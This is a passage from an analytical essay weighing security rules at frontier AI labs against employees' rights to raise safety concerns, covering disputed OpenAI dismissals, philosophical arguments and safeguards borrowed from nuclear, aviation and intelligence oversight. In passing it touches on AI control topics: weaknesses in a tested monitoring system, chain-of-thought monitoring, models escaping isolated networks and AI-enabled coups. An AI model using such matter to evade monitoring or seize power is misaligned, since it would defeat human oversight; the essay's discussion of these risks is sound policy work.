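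Nobody accused her of leaking, so clearer rules on confidential information wouldn't have prevented this dispute. If a colleague did complain about her, OpenAI had to take the complaint seriously and had good reason to keep it private for that colleague's sake. The complaint could be true despite her denial, and OpenAI could have had another motive even if the complaint was genuine.

Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, present her case as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing insiders. The timing of her dismissal is suspicious, but timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for most employees, because raising concerns is part of their job. If a safety researcher raises a concern every month, a dismissal for any reason will come within weeks of one.

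To find a pattern, a researcher would need to compare how often OpenAI dismisses people who have recently objected to something with how often it dismisses people in similar jobs who haven't. OpenAI doesn't publish those figures. A few disputed cases can't replace them, especially since the press is much more likely to report a critic's dismissal than that of someone who never complained.

### When a security breach is also a protected report

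A company's confidentiality rules mainly govern where information may go and how. Whistleblower protection depends on what the information reveals, who receives it and what the person reporting it believes. An email can therefore break a company rule and still be a protected disclosure. Suppose an engineer finds that her lab has hidden a failed safety test and emails the test record to California's attorney general from her personal account. Her security team will see confidential data leaving through an unapproved channel, even though the law protects her report.

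Courts have had to separate the two in other industries. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a personnel executive had copied about 1,800 pages of company files and given them to the lawyers handling her sex-discrimination claim. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the company could lawfully dismiss her for taking the files, but not for her lawyer's use of one of them in the case. It told judges to consider how an employee obtained a document, what she did with it, how sensitive it was, why she copied it, and whether she broke a clear policy that the company routinely enforced.

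That decision doesn't bind California's courts, but its questions apply well to the OpenAI dispute. Sending METR a record it had requested for its investigation would be easier to defend than discussing an unreleased model with a researcher who had no role in that investigation. A ban on Signal would help OpenAI's case more if the company had told staff about it and enforced it against everyone.

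Even if the three are right about the facts, they may not have a legal claim. California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator, so OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak purely for talking to METR without breaking that law's whistleblower provisions. Concerns that he and his colleagues raised with managers might have more protection.

### Why motive is hard to prove

An employer may have both a genuine reason and a bad one for a dismissal. Suppose ten people on a team use an unapproved messaging app. Their manager ignores it until one of them criticises a product launch, then dismisses her for using the app. She did break the rule, but she would still have her job if she had not criticised the launch.

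The best way to detect this is to compare her with colleagues who did the same thing, but a frontier lab may have too few of them. Korbak was METR's technical contact, so perhaps nobody else at OpenAI was exchanging the same kind of information with an evaluator at the time.

The company holds most of the other useful evidence. Internal messages could show whether managers wanted someone gone before they knew of any breach. A former employee can demand those messages in a lawsuit, but if her contract requires private arbitration, the public may never see them and her colleagues will learn little from the result.

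An investigation can also focus on critics without anyone intending it to. The article on Astra concerned a problem that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had written about, and according to Free Press Journal, *The Wall Street Journal* described them as campaigning inside OpenAI to keep its models' workings visible. They were therefore obvious people to question about the leak. Managers who disliked the campaign would have had a motive to get rid of them, and the three would have had a motive to leak, so their history does little to show which side is telling the truth.

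Investigators who search a suspect's phone and accounts may find a breach unrelated to the original leak. OpenAI had not publicly accused the three of being The Information's source, and the reason Wang says it gave her, access to an executive's email, has no obvious connection with the article. The breach may still have been serious. But people who openly raise concerns will face more of these searches than others, so an employer that punishes every breach it finds will punish critics more often, even if they follow the rules as well as everyone else.

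### The effect on colleagues

The three wrote that the dismissals, and what OpenAI was telling people about them, had left current employees "afraid to speak". Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". These are the views of people in a dispute with their former employer. Nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff, so it is unclear how many have become more cautious.

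Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, there is still good reason to expect the dismissals to have some effect on colleagues. In each of these disputes the company investigated the conduct, chose the penalty and decided how much to explain. It referred publicly only to "sensitive information", so colleagues have to guess what to avoid. They would know if it had said, for example, that it dismissed someone for sharing model designs without permission.

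Korbak's successor, for example, will have to decide whether to answer an evaluator's unexpected question during a phone call. She may not know whether Korbak's offence was using the wrong app, sharing too much detail or making METR's criticism easier to write. The safest answer for her career is that she must check with the legal department. If the evaluator has only three weeks to test a system, a few such delays could cause it to miss a flaw.

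METR still published criticism of OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported weaknesses in the monitoring system it had tested over the summer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI told METR that it had patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hadn't checked the repairs. However, METR had finished those tests seven weeks before the dismissals, when Korbak and his colleagues still worked at OpenAI. How freely staff answer the next evaluator's questions will be better evidence of how the dismissals affected them.

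## Can the risk of catastrophe justify limiting workers' rights?

People who want strict security at AI labs mostly accept that it burdens employees. They argue that the danger is great enough to justify the burden, in roughly five steps:

1. Someone who stole or sabotaged an advanced AI model could contribute to mass harm.
2. Insiders are one of the main routes to theft and sabotage.
3. Vetting, monitoring and secrecy reduce that risk.
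4. Employees accept these terms when they take the job.
5. The limits on their privacy, association and speech are therefore justified.

Even if the first four claims are true, supporters still have to show that each measure lowers the risk enough to justify the burden on employees, and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. A measure might burden employees heavily while lowering the risk only slightly, or a better lock might lower the risk just as much.

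### How much harm could a stolen model do?

Aschenbrenner describes the theft he fears most in *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on security. In this scenario, China steals a model that can do AI research just before an American lab starts using it, then builds better models with it. The United States loses its lead, and both countries rush ahead without checking that their systems are safe. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two would leave time for those checks, but a month or two would not.

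He conceded in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 would do China little good. The danger has grown since then. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Anthropic's Mythos as a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself and at scale.

The claim about mass harm is therefore plausible for the most capable models, but not for all work on AI. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares advanced labs to private nuclear facilities. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, would nevertheless treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and require federal clearances for the staff who work on them. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. His argument doesn't justify investigating a recruiter who has no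 access to a dangerous model. He also doesn't explain how a cleared researcher would report a danger.

### Are insiders the main route, and do the measures work?

Much of Arnold's evidence concerns attacks that need no employee, so vetting staff would not prevent them. He cites cheap attacks that could paralyse a data centre, Chinese-made parts that could give spies access, and a method of working out a small model's design from the power its hardware uses. Insiders become a more important threat as a lab fixes its technical weaknesses, so the case for investigating staff is stronger at labs that have already fixed theirs.

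Know-how is different because people carry it in their heads. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. He would vet and monitor that smaller group intensively. If his numbers are right, a lab could protect its best ideas without applying these measures to most of its staff.

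The evidence that vetting and monitoring catch insiders is weak, while the evidence for narrow access and alarms on specific actions is much better. Aschenbrenner also reports a security expert's view that, even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights of a human-level model if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. If the expert is right, a private lab that demands an employee's financial and family history is asking her to give up privacy for protection that would probably fail against the threat used to justify it. The vetting might still stop a weaker thief, but the lab would then have to defend it as a precaution against ordinary theft.

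Aschenbrenner also argues that a 10 per cent slowdown in research is worth accepting, because 90 per cent of American progress is better than losing all of it to theft. That comparison works only if labs would lose everything without the security measures and nothing with them, but most measures change the odds of theft by much less.

Better security could also increase the danger by making models more profitable to train, which encourages labs to race. Jordan points out in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. This is logical at the extreme, but so far labs and their investors have spent enormous sums even though, by Aschenbrenner's account, the labs have guarded their secrets badly.

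### What does an employee agree to?

An engineer at a frontier lab is usually well paid and could have worked elsewhere. If she understood the terms before she signed, the lab can fairly say it isn't forcing anything on her. Even the philosopher Robert Nozick, who firmly defended individual rights, thought people could waive them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a boxer, who waives his right not to be punched by agreeing to a match.

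But a boxer agrees to one fight under known rules, and he can give up. A lab's terms may be harder to escape. If every frontier lab requires the same questionnaire, an engineer who refuses it has to leave her field, though her pay makes this less harsh than it would be for a cleaner.

A lab can change the terms of employment after a worker has arrived, as NASA did to Caltech's scientists in 2007. By then she may have moved her family across the world. If she is in the United States on a work visa, she will generally have no more than 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. Her signature on the new form shows only that she preferred signing to losing her job, not that she would have taken the job on those terms.

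Duties that outlast the job raise a different problem, because a 25-year-old who promises lifelong secrecy can't know what she will learn at 30. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, rejects the idea that a freely made promise binds a person no matter what she promised to do. Libertarians tend to take contracts very seriously, but they can agree. An essay in the libertarian publication Mises Wire attacks the view that officials can oblige their staff to hide lawbreaking simply by classifying it.

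Consent therefore supports some measures much better than others. It is a good reason to let a lab log what a new recruit does on its computers, if the lab told her so before she accepted the offer, but a poor reason to impose a new foreign-contacts rule on someone who joined five years ago. A worker's consent does not justify keeping a danger from the public, because the people at risk were not party to the agreement.

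### Rights as limits on what anyone may do

If consent doesn't settle the matter, supporters of strict security have to argue that the danger outweighs the employee's rights. Nozick rejected this kind of weighing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. On his view, you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three, because each person has only one life and a gain to others doesn't make up for her loss.

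Nozick's objection would apply to a government that searched engineers' homes because doing so made the public safer on balance. But his theory gives engineers little protection from a private lab, because the rights he had in mind are rights against interference, and nobody has a right to a job at OpenAI. Under his theory, a lab could demand almost anything as a condition of employment if the employee agreed, so the doubts about consent apply here too. Nozick also left open, in a footnote, whether rights might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", which is what supporters of strict security say they are trying to do.

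### The person who bears the burden

T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, asked whether people could justify their conduct to each person it affects. In his definition, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct "that no one could reasonably reject". We find those principles by comparing one person's complaint with another's, without adding up many small complaints to outweigh a large one.

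A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult for AI. A vetting scheme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by one in 10,000, saving 1,000 lives on average. Spread over eight billion people, that lowers each person's chance of dying by only one in eight million. An engineer who faces a one-in-six chance of a false alarm, and perhaps the end of her career, has a much bigger complaint than anyone who would lose that tiny benefit. But if we judge complaints by what actually happens, and the catastrophe occurs, each of its victims has a far bigger complaint than she does.

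Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's prospects or their eventual outcomes, and Steuwer thinks framing the debate this way is unhelpful. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes a more basic objection. Nearly everything people do, including driving to work, puts someone at a small risk of serious harm. If one person's possible death were enough to rule out an act, almost nothing would be allowed, so society has to consider how many people an act would help or harm.

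Fried's objection is convincing here because the benefit of security is almost entirely a small reduction in risk for each of a great many people. Scanlon's approach is still useful for judging how a lab treats the few people its security measures harm. The engineer may have to accept that the lab will investigate some innocent people, but she could reasonably reject a rule that ends her career without letting her answer the allegation, since hearing her out would place almost no burden on the public.

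### How large a danger is large enough?

Many philosophers take a position between treating rights as absolute and simply adding up harms and benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* calls it threshold deontology. On this view, a right holds even when violating it would do some good, but gives way once the consequences of respecting it become terrible enough. A threshold deontologist might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand.

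In one version, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the violation, which suits AI labs because their measures range from mild to severe. A modest danger would be enough to justify checking an engineer's downloads. Stopping her from leaving her job, as Aschenbrenner's "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" might do, would be justified only if the danger were extreme.

Critics ask why the threshold for overriding rights should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred, and nobody has a good answer. Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty in practice. A lab that protects an employee's privacy accepts a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, not a certain one. If its managers consider only how terrible the catastrophe would be, they can justify any restriction that might conceivably help. They need to multiply the harm by how much the restriction reduces its probability, which nobody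 has estimated for most of these measures.

Supporters of strict security can fairly reply that employees are not the only people with rights, since the people they want to protect have rights too. Someone killed by a terrorist using a stolen model suffers a much worse violation than an engineer whose messages the lab reads. Nozick would answer that the lab is responsible for its own conduct and may not wrong its staff to prevent a wrong by someone else. That answer is weaker when the lab is not a bystander but built the dangerous model, because leaving the model poorly guarded exposes strangers to a risk the lab created.

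The risk of catastrophe shows that the lab owes the public protection, but not that its employees should give up rights to provide it. The lab could also spend more on secure hardware, give fewer people access, or delay building a model it can't protect. Its investors would lose money and time under these options. The danger justifies a serious restriction on staff only after the lab has done what it reasonably can at its own expense.

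### Secrecy can also make a catastrophe more likely

Secrecy may also raise the risk of catastrophe, because it can keep employees from warning others about danger. The discussion so far has assumed that secrecy lowers the risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that labs may never release some of their models, so outsiders can't test them. These internal models can be more capable than public ones, and staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. If such a model is dangerous, the people who work with it may be the only ones who see the danger.

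Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, once thought that openness about advanced AI would speed up a dangerous race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He expects rivals to race as fast as they can anyway. He also expects a lab to keep its first human-level system secret for months. A few dozen people would have to work out whether it is safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide what to do about any doubts they raised. He notes that Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project's work even though it was kept secret from Congress.

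Kokotajlo would still protect the weights. He wants labs to publish what their best systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe, and to let employees criticise that reasoning in public without prior approval. He also wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to the models. This would give rivals some useful information and might help people misuse the models, but he accepts these drawbacks.

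Leo Szilárd's career shows the difference between protecting a technique and suppressing a warning. In 1939 and 1940, as Aschenbrenner recounts, Szilárd was the leading advocate of secrecy among American nuclear physicists because he feared that Germany would use their results to build a bomb. In 1945 the Army used secrecy to keep his petition against bombing Japan from the public. He could consistently support keeping the research secret and still object to the Army's secrecy about his petition.

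Security can also prevent accidents. For instance, a model on an isolated network has fewer ways to escape. Whether a measure makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on how well it stops theft and how many warnings it prevents.

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a 4 per cent chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and stolen weights have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe from theft is 0.20 per cent. The lab also has a 10 per cent chance each year of creating a dangerous flaw that its managers miss or hide. Warnings from staff get 80 per cent of these flaws fixed in time, and each of the rest has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe from these flaws is 0.10 per cent.

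The lab then introduces a strict secrecy rule that halves the chance of theft but makes staff less willing to speak.

| | Flaws fixed after a warning | Yearly risk from theft | Yearly risk from accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Rule, few warnings lost | 75% | 0.10% | 0.125% | 0.225% |
| Rule, break-even point | 60% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Rule, many warnings lost | 50% | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.35% |

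The rule makes the world safer as long as warnings still fix more than 60 per cent of the flaws. Below that, it makes a catastrophe more likely, even though it works perfectly well against thieves. In general:

Change in risk = (*d* × *w* × *k*) − (*t* × *h*)

Here *d* is the chance of a dangerous flaw, *w* is the fall in the share of flaws that warnings fix, and *k* is the chance that an unfixed flaw causes a catastrophe. *t* is the fall in the chance that the weights are stolen, and *h* is the chance that stolen weights cause a catastrophe. With the invented numbers, the change is 0.005*w* − 0.001, which is zero when *w* is 0.20.

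The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed values, and nobody knows the real ones for any lab. If the rule cut the chance of theft only from 4 to 3 per cent, a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of flaws that get fixed would cancel the benefit. If instead stolen weights were twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, it would take a fall of 40 points.

The formula is still useful for comparing measures. Requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights doesn't stop anyone from giving a warning, so *w* is close to zero and almost any reduction in theft is a gain. Forbidding staff to speak to regulators could prevent many warnings but would stop hardly any thefts, because spies don't pass stolen weights to regulators.

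### Abuse of power and convenient secrets

Some researchers worry less about accidents than about the people in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. A conventional coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. If AI systems can do their work, the few people who run those systems matter more, and so do the employees who might notice what those people are doing.

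Kokotajlo describes how security could help a lab's leaders carry out a plot. An employee who told the president about plans they had hidden from him might get the project shut down. But if the leaders had already persuaded him that the project was vital and needed protection from China, his first thought on hearing the employee's report would be "Traitor!"

This is speculation, and loose security wouldn't prevent a coup either, since a would-be dictator could steal a poorly guarded model. So Forethought recommends better information security, more transparency and wider access to AI systems. The danger comes from rules that keep a model's use as secret as its weights.

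Other critics doubt that labs' warnings of catastrophe are sincere. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fears about AI to win regulation that would favour their own companies. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving away its model weights and stood to lose from rules against that. But commercial and safety reasons for secrecy overlap. Earlier that year, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to explain how it had built GPT-4.

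Governments have long exaggerated the need for secrecy. Delmas points out that US officials said publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would endanger troops, and that no evidence ever confirmed this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* adds that American classification rules let officials keep information secret without considering whether releasing it would help public debate.

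A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this shows that the danger from AI is imaginary. It is better to judge a lab's secrecy rules by whether they cover information that would help a thief or an attacker. Secrecy about a training method meets that standard, but a ban on revealing that managers ignored a test does not, because it protects only the company's reputation.

### When may an employee break secrecy?

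The philosophical literature on leaks mostly concerns governments, and much of it builds on Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983). Bok saw whistleblowing as dissent combined with an accusation. An accusation can ruin someone, so she thought whistleblowers should check their facts, use other channels first where they can, and treat the people they accuse fairly.

Delmas thinks that leaking a democratic government's secrets, which she calls "political vigilantism", is normally wrong because voters have authorised officials, not the leaker, to decide what stays secret. She thinks it can still be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy the public ought to debate, if lawful means have failed or would be useless, and if the leaker takes care to limit the harm.

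Her main objection is weaker when the secret belongs to a company. Nobody elected a lab's managers or authorised them to decide what the public may know about a danger it faces. Employees who reveal a lab's secret may break a promise or cause harm, but they don't override a democratic decision unless the government has classified the information.

Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, sets similar conditions and works out how a court could apply them. The discloser must believe that disclosure does the public interest more good than harm, and a reasonable person in her position would have to agree. She doesn't need pure motives. She should try internal channels and then an independent watchdog before going public, unless doing so would be useless or there is imminent danger to life, health or the environment.

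The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions for leaking. *Politics* (Noden, 2016), a profile in Princeton's alumni magazine, reports that he requires an abuse of public authority, clear and convincing evidence, and no disproportionate threat to public safety. The leaker must also use the least drastic means available and give her name, so that the public can judge her motives. At an AI lab, giving her name would expose her to the retaliation that keeps people silent. It seems more reasonable to let a source stay anonymous but ask for better evidence.

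Scholars also disagree about why governments punish so few leaks. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in nearly a century. He argued that officials tolerate leaking because it serves them, partly by reducing the mistrust that secrecy creates. Sagar (2013) replied that legal, technical and political obstacles stop officials from punishing more leaks. Either way, the public has benefited from leaks that officials could have punished but didn't. A lab that can search every employee's messages after each news story faces fewer technical obstacles to identifying leakers, so its staff can less easily break a bad rule when they have good reason to.

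Suppose an engineer publishes her lab's model weights because she thinks no company should control so powerful a system. The lab's control of the model may be a proper subject for public debate, but the weights aren't evidence of wrongdoing, and people can debate the subject without them. She can't remove the dangerous parts or take the file back, and anyone who wants to use the model for a cyberattack can get it. Her disclosure fails the conditions set by Delmas, Boot and Sagar because it does far more harm than her purpose requires.

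It would probably still fail if she had found the lab's leaders using the model to plan a coup. She could expose them by revealing the instructions they had given the model. Publishing the weights would not prove the plot, and it would create another danger.

In the other case, she publishes a concealed test result showing that a model already on sale gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon. She has told her managers and then the state attorney general, and neither has acted. She releases a short summary without the questions and answers, and gives the full record only to a regulator. Her disclosure is probably justified on Delmas's and Boot's conditions, because she has good evidence of a serious danger, has tried other channels and has limited the harm. Sagar's conditions would need some adjustment, since he wrote about abuses of public authority and the lab is a private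 company.

Even a short summary could tell an attacker that the model is worth trying, so she would need to consider whether people could act on the warning before others exploited it. She might also lack information that would change her mind. For example, the lab might have fixed the flaw after her test and told only another team. Boot allows the government to argue that a leaker didn't know enough to judge where the public interest lay, and a lab could argue the same. But if she had asked her managers whether the flaw was fixed and they had refused to answer, the lab would have a much weaker complaint about her mistake.

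## Which safeguards would let a lab be secure and its staff speak?

Employees who consider publishing a secret usually have no one left to tell. A lab can make this rarer by giving them a safe place to take a warning, and it can do so without weakening its security if that security doesn't depend on controlling what they say. Other industries have used most of the necessary safeguards for decades, and labs can learn as much from their failures as from their successes.

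### Limits on what anyone can do

Two-person approval and isolated computers apply to every employee, regardless of their debts or opinions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would enforce two-person approval with cryptography, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person has a working copy. It also reprints NIST's advice to rotate the pairs, which gives two colleagues less chance to plan a theft together.

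After Edward Snowden copied its files in 2013, the NSA adopted a two-person rule for its system administrators, a job Snowden had held. But in August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency hadn't consistently locked its server racks or meaningfully cut the number of people with privileged access. The same month, FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified files home for about twenty years.

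A cap on outgoing data is harder to neglect because hardware enforces it. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and its isolated network can send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 231 days to extract the weights. The same connection could carry more than 15,000 words of text every second.

Under the cap, a lab that trains one model at several sites would have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, which might make such training impractical. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The SL5 draft suggests saving capacity by removing a model's chain of thought from its answers before they cross the boundary. Safety researchers who monitor the chain of thought would then have to work inside the boundary or lose access to it.

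These measures limit the harm a conversation can do to a lab, because a researcher who calls a regulator can reveal what she knows but can't send the model. They don't stop someone from describing a training method to an outsider.

### Checks that match a person's access

American laboratories that work with the most dangerous germs and toxins use narrower vetting than the SL5 draft proposes. Since 2003 the FBI has checked everyone with access to these materials against a short list of disqualifying facts that Congress wrote into law. The list includes a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use and, for people who aren't permanent residents, citizenship of a country that the US government considers a sponsor of terrorism. University accountants who don't have access need no check, and a scientist who fails can appeal.

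In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a much more intrusive national programme for these scientists. One reason was that it found too little evidence that such programmes stop insiders to justify the burden on research. The government later required extra suitability checks, but only for people who handle the most dangerous agents.

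An AI lab that copied this approach would know less about its junior staff, and a spy could pass a light check and wait for promotion. The lab can address this by rechecking people before it gives them more access. Deciding what counts as access is harder. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that AI models inside a lab often have privileged access to code, training systems and weights. An engineer at a low sensitivity level may direct an AI agent that can open files she can't, so her level should depend on what her agents can reach.

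### What a security file may hold

The Privacy Act already forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, unless the person consents, a statute expressly authorises it, or the record falls within authorised law enforcement. Disability law requires private employers to keep employees' medical information in separate, confidential files.

A lab could adopt both limits by contract. Its security files would contain nothing about lawful politics, union activity or safety complaints. Only the insider-threat team could open the files, the system would log each access, and managers couldn't consult them when deciding promotions. The lab would delete questionnaire answers soon after an employee left. Keeping less information would also make the files less useful to a foreign spy who stole them.

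Some betrayals only become visible over years, so deleting records can make them harder to detect. The lab could therefore keep logs of who opened the model weights for much longer than notes about anyone's marriage. Exceptions to the limits on record-keeping are a bigger problem. In 1986 a federal appeals court let the Internal Revenue Service keep notes on speeches at tax protesters' meetings because the notes fell within its law-enforcement work. An insider-threat team could stretch an exception for "security" just as far, so someone outside the team should regularly inspect a sample of its files.

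### An appeal that can handle secret evidence

Defence contractors' employees gained hearings after *Greene v. McElroy*, and an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals now usually conducts them. The office publishes its judges' decisions without the employees' names, so a person with old debts can see how judges treated similar debts. A lab could hire retired judges to hear cases and publish decisions in the same way, and give them the power to restore an employee's access. These hearings would add little security risk if the lab suspended the employee's access to the weights, but not her pay, until the judge decided.

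Secret evidence makes a fair hearing harder. British tribunals sometimes use a special advocate, a lawyer with a clearance who sees the evidence and challenges it on the employee's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the employee without permission.

The Home Office suspended Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, and withdrew his clearance in 2006 after police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. Police released the brother without charge. Tariq claimed discrimination, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that the tribunal could hear secret evidence without giving him even a summary of it. A special advocate might notice that an investigator had relied on a weak source, but only Tariq could say whether he had spoken to his cousin in years. A lab's rules should therefore guarantee employees a summary of the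 evidence against them that is specific enough to answer. If the lab thinks even a summary would expose a source, it could move the employee to other work instead of dismissing her.

### Separating leak investigators from safety complaints

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began secretly monitoring the computers of scientists it suspected of leaking a manufacturer's confidential data. The same scientists had been warning Congress that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software gave the agency copies of their messages to members of Congress, their lawyers and the Office of Special Counsel, including their complaints about the agency.

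A lab can reduce this risk by having different people receive safety complaints and investigate leaks. Staff who receive complaints wouldn't tell leak investigators who had made them. Before investigators read anyone's messages, a lawyer outside the investigation would remove those to regulators, legal advisers and the safety channel. A spy might try to hide stolen material by copying the safety channel into his emails, so the lawyer would have to read the messages rather than just sort them by address. That would slow urgent investigations by a few hours.

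Separating the teams does little if both answer to the same executive. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had mistreated employees who raised safety concerns, and ordered it to hire outside overseers to monitor how it handled such concerns. The NRC ended the arrangement in 1999, once satisfied that conditions had improved. The company had a strong reason to cooperate because its reactors were shut down and it needed the NRC's permission to restart them, but no American regulator has comparable power over a frontier lab.

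### Formal dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC also has a procedure for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a technical decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel, usually of three people, studies it and writes a report. One member is chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides the case, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. She can also ask the agency to publish the file when the case is over.

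Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The agency published the case file that September, a few weeks after the Associated Press revealed his objection, so other engineers could read both sides.

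This procedure would barely weaken an AI lab's security, since the panel can consist of people who already have access. It also produces a dated record that the employee raised a technical objection, which makes it harder for her managers to describe her later as just disgruntled. Its weakness is that an insider makes the final decision. A lab that is hiding a dangerous capability could appoint a panel and ignore it, so the employee needs somewhere to go after losing her appeal.

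### Confidential reports of mistakes in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

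The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty for an accidental violation, although it may still record one. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations get no such protection. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who sent one.

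A similar system would suit the many security failures at a lab that have nothing to do with spying. An engineer who emails a confidential result to the wrong person would have a reason to report it that afternoon, while the lab can still limit the damage. Some careless people would escape punishment, but the system would not protect spies, because their acts are deliberate.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve at a lab than in aviation, because only about four people might have seen a particular test, while hundreds of thousands of people fly aircraft in the United States. The outside body would have to hold some reports back until it could combine them with others. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet.

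### An outsider who may hear the secret

An employee who has lost an internal appeal needs someone she can lawfully tell everything she knows. For classified work in the United States, that person is usually an inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. An inspector general has investigators and can demand an agency's records, but he works in the executive branch and the president can dismiss him. A committee is independent of the president and can hold hearings or cut a budget, but it has few technical staff and its members belong to parties with a stake in the outcome.

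Britain has a third kind of recipient, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, intelligence staff can give the Commissioner information relevant to the Commissioner's work without breaching their duty of confidence. The Commissioner doesn't belong to the agencies or to a political party, and the Commissioner's inspectors already have access to secret files. There is little public evidence on how often staff use this route or what happens when they do.

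An equivalent for AI would be a small public office with a few security-vetted scientists. An employee would tell them what she had seen without bringing any files. The scientists would then go to the lab, ask for the relevant record and read it there. Congress could give the office the power to demand that record and require it to tell a regulator when it confirmed a serious danger. Congress could also protect employees who went to the office.

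An office that hears secrets from every lab would itself be a security risk, because foreign governments would want to recruit its staff. It should keep few notes, and its staff should accept the strictest vetting in the system, which is easier to justify for twenty officials than for thousands of engineers. The office could also grow too friendly with the labs it visits every month. A fixed term for its director and a public count of cases opened and confirmed would help prevent this.

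### Written rules for outside evaluators

The dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR was partly about what OpenAI had allowed him to send, and the company still hasn't published the rule. It has since agreed terms with outside evaluators, and some of those terms are public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff would assess its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

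Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff approved by OpenAI will have six weeks of access from early December. Transluce takes no payment. It can ask for more access and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is the closest OpenAI has to a cleared outside recipient, although it is part of the organisation it oversees.

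The terms are stricter for conversations with staff. Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another condition, that Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

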